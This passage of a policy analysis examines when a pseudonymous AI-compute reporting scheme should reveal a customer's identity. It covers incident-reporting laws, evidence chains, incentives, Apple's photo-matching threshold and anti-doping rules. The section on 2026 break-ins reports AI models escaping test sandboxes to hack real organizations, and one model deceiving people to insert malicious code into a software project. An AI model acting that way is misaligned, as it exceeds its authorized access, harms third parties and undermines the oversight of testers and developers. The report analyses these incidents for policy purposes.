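- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behavior.

Of the four kinds of incident in California's definition, only deception can count before any harm occurs. If thieves copied customer 4417's weights and sold them, the state's reporting duty would not apply until somebody got hurt or the theft led to a catastrophe. The final text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same four-part definition and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

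The EU's definition is broader. According to SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Article 73 of the AI Act applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, which the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out in detail for companies that sign it. The code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights. It defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. Developers don't have to report near misses separately, but they should mention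 related ones when they report a serious incident.

| | Deadline for the developer | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | When the developer discovers the incident (or the imminent risk) |
| New York | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe it |
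| EU code | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, Article 73 generally sets a 15-day limit for high-risk systems, with shorter limits for deaths and widespread infringements.

When the reporting period starts matters more than how many days it lasts. Suppose customer 4417 sees strong signs of an incident on day 40 and finishes investigating on day 60. New York would expect a report by day 43. In California, the customer could argue that it discovered the incident only on day 60, which would give it until day 75.

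### What a clerk could check

These definitions mix conditions that a clerk or a program can confirm with matters of opinion.

| Legal wording | What a clerk could check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "Death or bodily injury" | Medical and death records | Whether the model or the stolen weights caused it |
| More than 50 people or $1 billion | The number of victims and, eventually, insurance claims | Whether the developer's conduct "materially" contributed |
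| "Unauthorized access" to weights | Access logs and the list of authorized users | Whether an insider went beyond a vague permission |
| "Loss of control" | Very little, because neither state defines the term | Almost everything |
| "Deceptive techniques" against the developer | Logs of the model's actions | Whether it was deceptive, and how much risk it demonstrates |
| "Serious and irreversible disruption" | How long a service was down | Whether the disruption was serious and irreversible |

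For every kind of harm in the table, someone would also have to determine whether an AI model caused it. If a hospital's computers fail after a cyberattack and a patient dies, a clerk can confirm the death but not whether it would have happened without an AI model's help. Under the EU code, a developer should file a report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was responsible. That standard makes sense for a warning system, but two careful people could disagree about whether it has been met. Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

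These laws can be worded vaguely because the office that receives a report can ask questions before it acts, whereas an automatic release of the customer's identity is final.

### From an incident to a training run

The escrow holder also has to open the right file, which requires a chain of evidence from the incident to the customer.

| Link | Record that could establish it | What can break it |
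|---|---|---|
| Incident to model | The logs of whoever was running the model | A private copy may keep no logs, and the victim sees only network traffic |
| Model to developer | The developer's own records, or a public release | Someone else may have modified the model |
| Developer to training run | A fingerprint of the weights, which the developer files under its code when the run ends | One model can come from several runs |
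| Training run to customer | The sealed identity file | The file may name a reseller or a false owner, or may no longer exist |

If each of the four links has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the whole chain has a 66 percent chance. About one release in three would identify the wrong customer or nobody useful, even if the incident was real.

Fingerprints would help most with models that the developer keeps on its own rented chips. They could also identify versions that never reached the public, as long as the developer submits a fingerprint for each version it saves. But changing a single weight gives the file a completely different fingerprint.

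Open weights break the link between an incident and the customer in a more basic way. Suppose customer 4417 publishes its model, and a criminal spends an afternoon fine-tuning a copy and uses it to attack a hospital. The modified copy matches no fingerprint on file, and the fine-tuning is far too small for a provider to report. Investigators might still compare the two models' weights and conclude that the criminal's copy came from customer 4417's model. The sealed file would then reveal the identity of customer 4417, who may never have heard of the criminal.

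An incident can also happen years after training, when the customer has stopped renting chips and the escrow holder has destroyed the identity file. Under the EU code, developers keep incident records for at least five years. With an incident trigger, the escrow holder would have to keep identity files for as long as anyone was likely to use the model, which could be indefinitely if the weights are open.

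### The break-ins of 2026

Two sets of events in 2026 show how such a trigger might work. All the events happened during cybersecurity tests, with the models' usual safeguards against hacking switched off.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that four Claude models broke into real organizations' systems while trying to complete simulated hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic discovered this after OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models had escaped a test and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its records two days later, reviewed 141,006 test runs, and had found three incidents by July 24, the earliest from April. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach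 had noticed anything.

The search also missed a January break-in, which Anthropic disclosed in September. It had found the break-in in August while gathering records for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

Britain's AISI found its own case much faster. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

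None of these events seems to meet California's or New York's definition. They caused no known deaths or injuries, and no damage close to the scale of a catastrophe. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, and in AISI's test the model deceived outsiders, not its developer. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's incident either, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. OpenAI, which originally opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

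The EU code might cover Anthropic's break-ins as serious cybersecurity breaches. In one, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and someone would have to decide whether that was serious enough to count. AISI's case looks more like a near miss.

### Developer, tester or customer?

Even if the definitions had fit, it isn't obvious whose name the trigger should have released.

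| | Anthropic's break-ins | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Who discovered it | Anthropic, months later in some cases | AISI, within three days |
| Who set up the test | Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner | AISI |
| Who trained the model | Anthropic | Anthropic for 17 actions, OpenAI for two |

A victim who traced the attack would at best have reached the machines that ran the test. A trigger that released the name of whoever rented those machines might have exposed the testers. That would be right if the renter had deliberately used the model as a weapon, but here the testers were trying to measure a danger. The escrow holder probably wouldn't have a file on them anyway, because running a test takes far less compute than the training runs that providers report.

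A trigger aimed at the training run would have named Anthropic and OpenAI. This would have revealed nothing new, since the testers already knew whose models they were and both companies published accounts of what happened. The same will soon be true of more developers under New York's law. Any developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to file its name and owners with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. An incident trigger would mainly matter for smaller or foreign developers that use a powerful model internally or under another company's brand.

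The trigger might also single out one developer for behavior that is common. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran AISI's scenario in simulation and found that the problems were especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but that other companies' models showed similar ones. The trigger could therefore expose one customer rather than another partly because a tester happened to run that customer's model.

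Even a careful investigation does not always settle the cause. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. By September, it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A rule that revealed customers only when their models were misaligned would have led to different decisions in July and September about the same events.

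### Why a developer might stay quiet

Developers are often the only ones who know about an incident, so a trigger that fires when they report it gives them a reason not to. Let q be the chance that someone else uncovers an unreported incident, P the fine for not reporting it, and U, as before, the customer's loss from being identified. If both reporting and getting caught reveal the customer's name, it pays to report only when:

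q(P + U) > U

Suppose U is $5 million and the fine is $1 million, the maximum in California and for a first violation in New York. The developer would then report only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 83 percent. New York's maximum of $3 million for later violations lowers this threshold to 63 percent. The chance of discovery can be far lower, since the victims in Anthropic's case hadn't noticed the break-ins.

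Smaller developers have no such incentive. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but their fines for not reporting apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. P is zero for the rest, so an obscure front would never gain by reporting itself.

If the developer could instead report pseudonymously under its code, it would lose only the cost of preparing the report. At $60,000 of staff time, reporting would be cheaper on average than staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was above 1 percent. This estimate leaves out reputation and possible lawsuits, which could favor either choice, but the difference is large enough that they probably wouldn't reverse the result.

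Aviation offers some evidence that people report more when the system protects them. In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for reporting safety problems, but handed it to NASA the next year so that pilots wouldn't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report, although the protection doesn't extend to accidents or crimes. Denmark went further in 2001 and passed a law promising air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity for most mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year.

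Denmark also made it an offense not to report, so confidentiality alone doesn't explain the increase in reports, and many of the new reports may have been about minor problems. A company hiding a training run also has more to lose than a controller who let two planes get too close. Still, Denmark protected those who reported and penalized those who didn't, and that combination suits pseudonymous reporting well.

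Under their AI incident laws, California and New York know which developer sent a report but withhold its identity from the public. Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and their annual summaries must be anonymous.

### Employees who speak up

When a developer hides an incident, the regulator may hear about it only from an employee. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing "covered employees" who disclose a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to certain authorities. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across the evidence by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies under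 SB 53.

Pseudonymous reporting creates an extra risk for these employees. Only three people at a small developer may know about an incident, so if the developer's identity is revealed the day after one of them complains, the developer could easily work out whom to blame. The regulator should be able to receive a tip about customer 4417 and ask questions through the provider without revealing that an employee prompted the questions.

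### Causing an incident to learn a name

A rival or an official could also use an incident trigger to expose a customer on purpose, most simply by making an accusation. Both states must let members of the public report incidents, and the form requires little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The offices may review these reports but don't have to. If such a report were enough to fire the trigger, a competitor could set it off with very little effort.

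Requiring proof of harm would stop false accusations but not real incidents that someone sets up. A rival could buy access to customer 4417's model and get it to attack something, or steal the weights and use them for an attack. The evidence would correctly lead to customer 4417's model, even though the rival caused the incident.

Official testers have an even better opportunity to provoke an incident. Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If each run had the same independent chance, ten runs would produce at least one incident about 90 percent of the time. AISI acknowledges that its own choices contributed. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the model to conclude that it couldn't finish the task within the rules. A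 regulator that wanted the customer's name could repeat those conditions until an incident occurred. AISI's case shows no sign of this motive, and AISI already knew which companies' models it was testing.

Drafters could prevent this by excluding incidents during tests, but the trigger would then have missed every incident described here, including OpenAI's. A safer rule would let incidents during tests lead to an investigation without releasing names, which would also avoid discouraging customers from testing.

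### An allegation, a report or a finding

After the same incident, the customer's name could be released at very different times, depending on what triggers the release. The table applies each option to the three break-ins Anthropic found on July 24, assuming the laws were all in force and covered those break-ins.

| The trigger fires on | When the name would come out | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
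| An allegation by an outsider | Probably never, because the victims hadn't noticed | Anyone who can fill in a form |
| The developer's report | By July 27 in New York, July 29 under the EU code or August 8 in California | The developer |
| An outside investigator's finding | Early November at the earliest | The investigator |

The November date comes from an agreement that Anthropic had signed by September 9 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's investigation was to last eight weeks and could be extended. Even if it had started on September 9 and finished on time, the result would have arrived more than 100 days after Anthropic found the break-ins. Customer 4417 could have completed another training run by then.

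Of the three possible triggers, only a finding from an independent investigator is a reasonable basis for releasing the customer's name. An allegation is too easy to abuse, and a trigger based on the developer's report would punish developers for reporting honestly. The finding should state that the incident caused a defined harm, that the weights match a fingerprint recorded under the customer's code, and that no outsider set the incident up. As with a capability finding, whoever signed it would be making the judgment.

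A regulator that can't wait for a finding could send customer 4417 a formal notice through the customer's provider, asking for an account of a suspected incident within 72 hours. The customer could answer under its code and remain pseudonymous. If it didn't answer, the escrow holder would release its name, as it would for a missing capability test. If a rival invented an incident, an honest customer would have to do some paperwork but would keep its pseudonym. A front company could send a false account, but the regulator could at least check it against the provider's logs. The notice would also have to reach customers who had stopped renting, so each customer would need to keep a working contact address with the escrow holder for as long as its file existed.

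## How should triggers be combined, and what should follow when one fires?

Requiring two events before releasing a customer's name exposes fewer harmless customers but misses more harmful ones. Releasing the name after any one of several events has the opposite effect. One way to require two events is to send a suspected customer a notice and release the name only if they don't answer. Few harmless customers will both raise suspicion and ignore the notice.

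Suppose each of four triggers catches 80 percent of customers of concern, wrongly fires on 2 percent of the rest, and fires independently of the others. If any one trigger is enough to unmask a customer, a harmless customer has a 0.98⁴, or 92.2 percent, chance of keeping its pseudonym, so the scheme wrongly unmasks 7.8 percent of harmless customers. If two specific triggers must both fire, it wrongly unmasks only 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent, but catches only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of customers of concern. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 customers, 5 of them of concern.

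| What releases the name | Harmless customers exposed | Customers of concern caught | Share of releases that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger, used alone | 20 | 4 | 17% |
| Any one of the four | 77 | 5 | 6% |
| Two particular triggers together | 0.4 | 3.2 | 89% |
| Any two of the four | 2.3 | 4.9 | 68% |

The favorable result in the last row, catching nearly everyone while exposing about two harmless customers, depends on the triggers being independent, which they aren't.

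### Triggers that fire on the same customers

A harmless developer that does a very large training run is more likely to end up with a capable model than one that does a small run. More people will probably use that model, so it will have more chances to be involved in an incident. Three of the four triggers would therefore tend to fire on the same few companies.

Medical researchers have worked out what this does to combined tests. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, explain that when two tests tend to make the same false alarms, a rule that accepts either result produces fewer of them than independence would predict, and a rule that requires both produces more. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives the correction. If f₁ and f₂ are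 the two false-alarm rates and c is their covariance, which measures how far the alarms coincide, then:

chance that both fire wrongly = f₁f₂ + c

The same correction applies to the customers each trigger catches. The table uses two triggers with the same rates as before.

| How far the two triggers overlap | Harmless exposed, either fires | Harmless exposed, both must fire | Of concern caught, either fires | Of concern caught, both must fire |
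|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.96% | 0.04% | 96% | 64% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 3.4% | 0.63% | 91% | 69% |
| They always fire together | 2% | 2% | 80% | 80% |

Even a modest correlation makes the wrongful rate for the "both" rule about 16 times higher. With complete overlap, the second trigger adds nothing.

Two triggers can also catch entirely different customers of concern. Suppose there are 100 such customers, of which 50 are listed laboratories with ordinary models and 50 are unlisted companies with dangerous ones. If a list match catches 40 of the laboratories and a capability finding catches 40 of the companies, accepting either trigger catches 80 customers, while requiring both catches none.

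In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025) use influenza as an example of when one positive result is enough. If types A and B are both circulating, a patient who tests positive for either has influenza, whatever the other test shows. A list match and a capability finding are more like tests for two types of influenza than two tests for the same type. It makes sense to require agreement within a trigger, as when a name and a registration number must both match, but to let any one trigger release the name.

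If any one trigger is enough to release an identity, wrongful releases add up across triggers, and the least accurate trigger can account for most of them. Three triggers that each wrongly fire on 0.1 percent of harmless customers expose about 0.3 percent in total. Adding a fourth that wrongly fires on 2 percent raises the total to about 2.3 percent. To keep the total below 1 percent with four equally accurate triggers, each would have to wrongly fire on less than about 0.25 percent.

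Requiring several conditions also makes avoidance easier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a party hiding a violation will choose the check least likely to catch it, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. Similarly, if two triggers must both fire before a customer's identity is revealed, the customer needs to avoid only whichever is easier to avoid.

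The US rule on remote access to chips requires a license only if its conditions on computing power, headquarters and knowledge are all met. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping computing for customers from the covered countries separate from other computing. This is ordinary legal advice, but an operator could use the same separation to keep each of several unlinked sites just below the computing-power threshold.

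### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

A scheme can also wait for the same kind of event to happen many times. Apple (2021) published a design for finding known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos, its online photo storage, without learning about anyone's other pictures:

1. The phone computes a fingerprint of each photo it is about to upload. Unlike the fingerprints of files and model weights, this one is meant to stay the same if someone resizes or crops the picture.
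2. The phone compares the fingerprint with an encrypted list of known images. The encryption hides the result from the phone, which attaches it to the photo in a sealed "voucher".
3. Apple's servers can open an account's matching vouchers only after the number of matches passes a threshold, initially about 30. Below the threshold they can't even count the matches, because the phone mixes in fake vouchers.
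4. Above it, the servers see low-resolution copies of the matching photos and nothing else. A different fingerprinting method checks them again.
5. A human reviewer looks at the copies. If they show abuse, Apple disables the account and reports the user to a child-protection organization.

Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be below one in a trillion. It had found three false matches in a test on 100 million harmless photos, but to be safe it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate. At the assumed rate, someone with a million photos would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false match, but practically no chance of 30 if the errors were independent.

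The threshold protects people better against accidental false matches than against deliberate ones. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) altered ordinary pictures until their fingerprints matched chosen targets, and succeeded with about 90 percent of the 10,000 pictures they tried. They warned that an attacker could frame an innocent user. Somebody who can make one false match can make 30, so requiring 30 matches doesn't stop such an attacker. Apple's remaining defenses were the second fingerprint and the reviewer, which the researchers didn't test.

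Apple paused the plan after a month of public protest, according to Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*, and decided to abandon it in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). In a letter that Pitz reproduces, Apple's privacy director wrote that scanning everyone's photos would give data thieves new targets, and that governments could demand searches for political or religious material. The director also mentioned innocent parents caught by other companies' systems over pictures of their babies, but did not say that the 30-match calculation was wrong. Even with a very low error rate, people might have used the system for other purposes.

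No US law required Apple to continue. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit over child sexual abuse images on iCloud, finding that no existing law requires companies to search for them proactively. Providers could just as easily abandon a compute scheme that relied on their goodwill.

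### Would a count of flags work for compute?

A compute scheme could use a threshold like Apple's and release a name only after several flags, such as signs of a split run, a suspicious owner and an early-warning test result, so that a single weak flag would not expose anyone. The numbers are much less favorable than Apple's, though, because a scheme might have six kinds of flag instead of thousands of photos, and each would be wrong far more often than once in a million.

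If six independent flags each fire on 10 percent of harmless customers and 50 percent of customers of concern, releasing the name when at least three fire would expose 1.6 percent of harmless customers and catch 66 percent of customers of concern. Requiring at least four would reduce those figures to 0.13 percent and 34 percent.

Real flags would overlap more than this. A company that trains one model at two data centers might set off the speed test, the test for added-up jobs and the test for outside traffic. The rule should count those as one flag because they come from a single project. Even then, an official who wanted to identify a company could look for reasons to raise the last flag needed, since many flags involve judgment.

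Apple's hidden count would also prevent anyone from following up on the first few flags. It would be better to use the count to trigger the next step automatically. For example, three flags with different causes could require the regulator to send the customer a formal notice.

### When a customer misses a deadline or blocks a check

Failure to report by a deadline is an attractive trigger because it is easy to check, and the scheme could use it for routine declarations as well as capability tests. However, a missed deadline doesn't distinguish a customer who forgot from one acting as a front.

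Anti-doping officials have dealt with this problem for years. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 International Standard for Results Management*, its procedure for suspected violations, requires selected athletes to say where a tester can find them during one hour of every day. Three missed tests or faulty filings within 12 months count as a violation, even if every sample was clean. A second failure counts only if the athlete has already received notice of the first, and athletes get up to 48 hours to correct a faulty filing. The first failure expires if two more don't follow within 12 months.

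The notice would work well for compute, but three chances in a year would be too many, because Customer 4417 could ignore two declarations and finish its 100-day run. The US export control agency, BIS, allows even more time. In October 2022, it said it would put a foreign company on its Unverified List, for parties whose use of American goods it can't confirm, after 60 days without a completed inspection. After another 60 days, it would start the process for the stricter Entity List if the company's government was to blame for the delay, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

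Two 48-hour notices would be quicker and would still prevent most mistakes. If 1,000 honest customers file monthly and each has a 2 percent chance of missing a deadline, they will miss about 240 declarations a year. If each notice has a 5 percent chance of going unanswered, about 12 of those declarations will still be missing after the first notice and fewer than one after the second. The provider should send the second notice by another route, perhaps to whoever pays the bills, because it would achieve nothing if both went to the same abandoned mailbox. The two notices would give a front at most four extra days, about 4 percent of its run.

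A missed declaration is usually the customer's fault. Other kinds of obstruction may not be.

| Event | Innocent explanation | Response before any release |
|---|---|---|
| Missed declaration | A staff error or a lost message | Two notices by different routes, 48 hours each |
| Disabled meter | A hardware fault, or maintenance by the provider | Pause the job until the meter works |
| Refused inspection | Trade secrets, or a foreign law that forbids it | Offer a second date and an inspector bound to secrecy |

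The provider controls the meter, so a meter failure shouldn't automatically reveal the customer. A proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has a useful alternative, which is to require operators to power off chips whose use inspectors can't adequately verify and have inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. A pause costs money but can be undone. The escrow holder should release the name only if the logs show that the customer's own account disabled the meter and the customer then ignores both notices.

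Refused inspections are harder to judge when a foreign government may be responsible. JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* reports that many Chinese companies blamed their government's policies for inspections they couldn't complete. If the trigger applied despite this excuse, it would expose companies for something they didn't control, but an exemption would let any government protect a front company by forbidding inspections. Suspending the rental avoids this choice, because the customer keeps its pseudonym but can't keep training.

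### The first 48 hours

Once a trigger fires, the scheme needs a plan for releasing the name and correcting mistakes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at detection and does not specify a response. Most of the steps below therefore come from reasoning about the scheme, not from experience with one.

A short delay before the authority learns the customer's name would let the customer correct the record, but it would also warn a front company, which could then copy the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer in under half an hour. The provider should therefore block large outgoing transfers before it sends the warning. It could usually let the training continue, which would avoid wasting $960,000 if the run uses 10,000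 chips at $2 per chip-hour and the delay lasts 48 hours. A run spread over several data centers might have to stop, because its parts exchange large files. The block would not affect versions of the model that the customer had already copied.

During the 48 hours, the customer could argue only that the triggering event had not happened, not that its model was harmless. Customer 4417 might show that its provider had mistakenly billed it for 2,000 chips it never received, and that it would therefore cross 10²⁵ operations about a week later than the auditor calculated. A company whose name resembles a listed laboratory's could show that it has a different registration number. Someone other than the original checker should hear the objection, and the escrow holder should release the name when the 48 hours end unless that reviewer finds an error.

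### Does a right to contest bring judgment back?

How much judgment a review reintroduces depends on the trigger. A reviewer can settle a dispute over chip-hours by repeating the arithmetic. If the trigger is a capability finding, confirming that the event happened could mean checking that the tester signed the finding or checking that the tester was right. Checking only the signature is quick but leaves a bad test in place. Reviewing the test requires another expert opinion, which could take weeks. The law should limit the 48-hour review to checking the signature, the fingerprint of the weights and whether the tester followed the published procedure.

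Anti-doping rules show how a simple trigger can accumulate exceptions. Counting three failures takes no judgment, but WADA also requires each failure to be at least negligent. The authority presumes negligence once it has proved the basic facts, and the athlete may try to show otherwise. For a missed test, the authority must also show that the tester made a reasonable effort to find the athlete. These protections are fair, but they require somebody to decide whether the athlete was careless and whether the tester's effort was reasonable. Revealing a customer's identity can't be undone, so a compute scheme should allow some of this judgment, provided that it can only stop a release. An official who can block a mistaken release has much less power over a customer than one who can order a release without a trigger.

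### Country first, name later

Apple's reviewers would have seen low-resolution copies before anyone reported a user. The escrow holder could similarly reveal customer 4417's country or industry first and the name later, so the regulator could decide which agency should handle the case.

Like the code itself, revealing the country first protects a customer's identity only when there are many customers. If 324 customers are spread evenly over 12 countries, naming the country leaves 27 candidates. If there are only 12 customers, each in a different country, naming the country identifies the customer. Staging is therefore least useful for the largest runs, which few customers carry out.

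If an official chooses when to begin the second stage, which reveals the customer's name, customers from unpopular countries may be named more often than others after the same event. A fixed delay would prevent this. The customer's country could be revealed when the trigger fires, and the name 48 hours later unless the reviewer had found an error.

### When hours matter

Suppose customer 4417's model is attacking a hospital from chips the customer rents. The regulator can stop the attack without knowing the customer's name by giving the code 4417 to the provider, which knows which machines to shut down. The name becomes urgent only if the danger extends beyond the data center, for example because the customer has copied the weights to another country and the police need to find the customer.

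| Measure | In an ordinary case | When the weights have already left |
|---|---|---|
| Country or industry first | Helps choose the right agency | Skip it |
| 48 hours to contest | Catches mistakes in the records | Hear the objection after the release |
| Limits on further use | Keep the name in one office | Keep them, but let agencies named in advance receive it |
| New code and compensation | Follow a confirmed error | Same, since neither delays the release |

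If officials decide what counts as an emergency, they could use an emergency exception so often that the rule has little effect. The exception should instead depend on something that can be checked in the provider's logs, such as an outgoing transfer as large as the model after a trigger has fired. Honest customers also make backups, so this condition would sometimes be met when there is no emergency, but the exception would only remove the delay, and a release would still require a trigger. The escrow holder should also publish how often it uses the exception.

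### Repairing a mistake

If the reviewer finds an error after the release, the authority can delete the file, but its staff may remember the name, so limits on use have to apply from the start. The authority could use the name only to deal with the event that triggered its release. It would have to log everyone who saw the name, and an outside auditor should check the log. A tax office or a trade negotiator would need separate legal grounds to get the name, because Apple's fear that its system would spread to other purposes applies here too.

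Giving the customer a new code would stop people who later saw the leaked name from connecting it to future reports. Changing the code in the middle of a run would work badly, because the regulator would see customer 4417's 10,000 chips disappear from the reports on Tuesday and 10,000 chips appear under a new code at the same data center. The change should wait until the next run, and the issuing body should privately carry forward any total that still counts toward a threshold.

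Compensation would make wrongful unmasking cost something, though it can't restore secrecy. If the payment were fixed, the customer wouldn't have to reveal more secrets to prove its loss.

A common fund should pay for honest errors, because a provider that had to pay for every one might stop reporting doubtful readings. A provider that falsified its records, or a checker that skipped a required step, should repay the fund. If identification costs a customer $5 million, as assumed earlier, covering one mistake a year among 50 customers would require $100,000 from each. That is about 0.2 percent of the $48 million that customer 4417 would spend on its 100 days at $2 per chip-hour.
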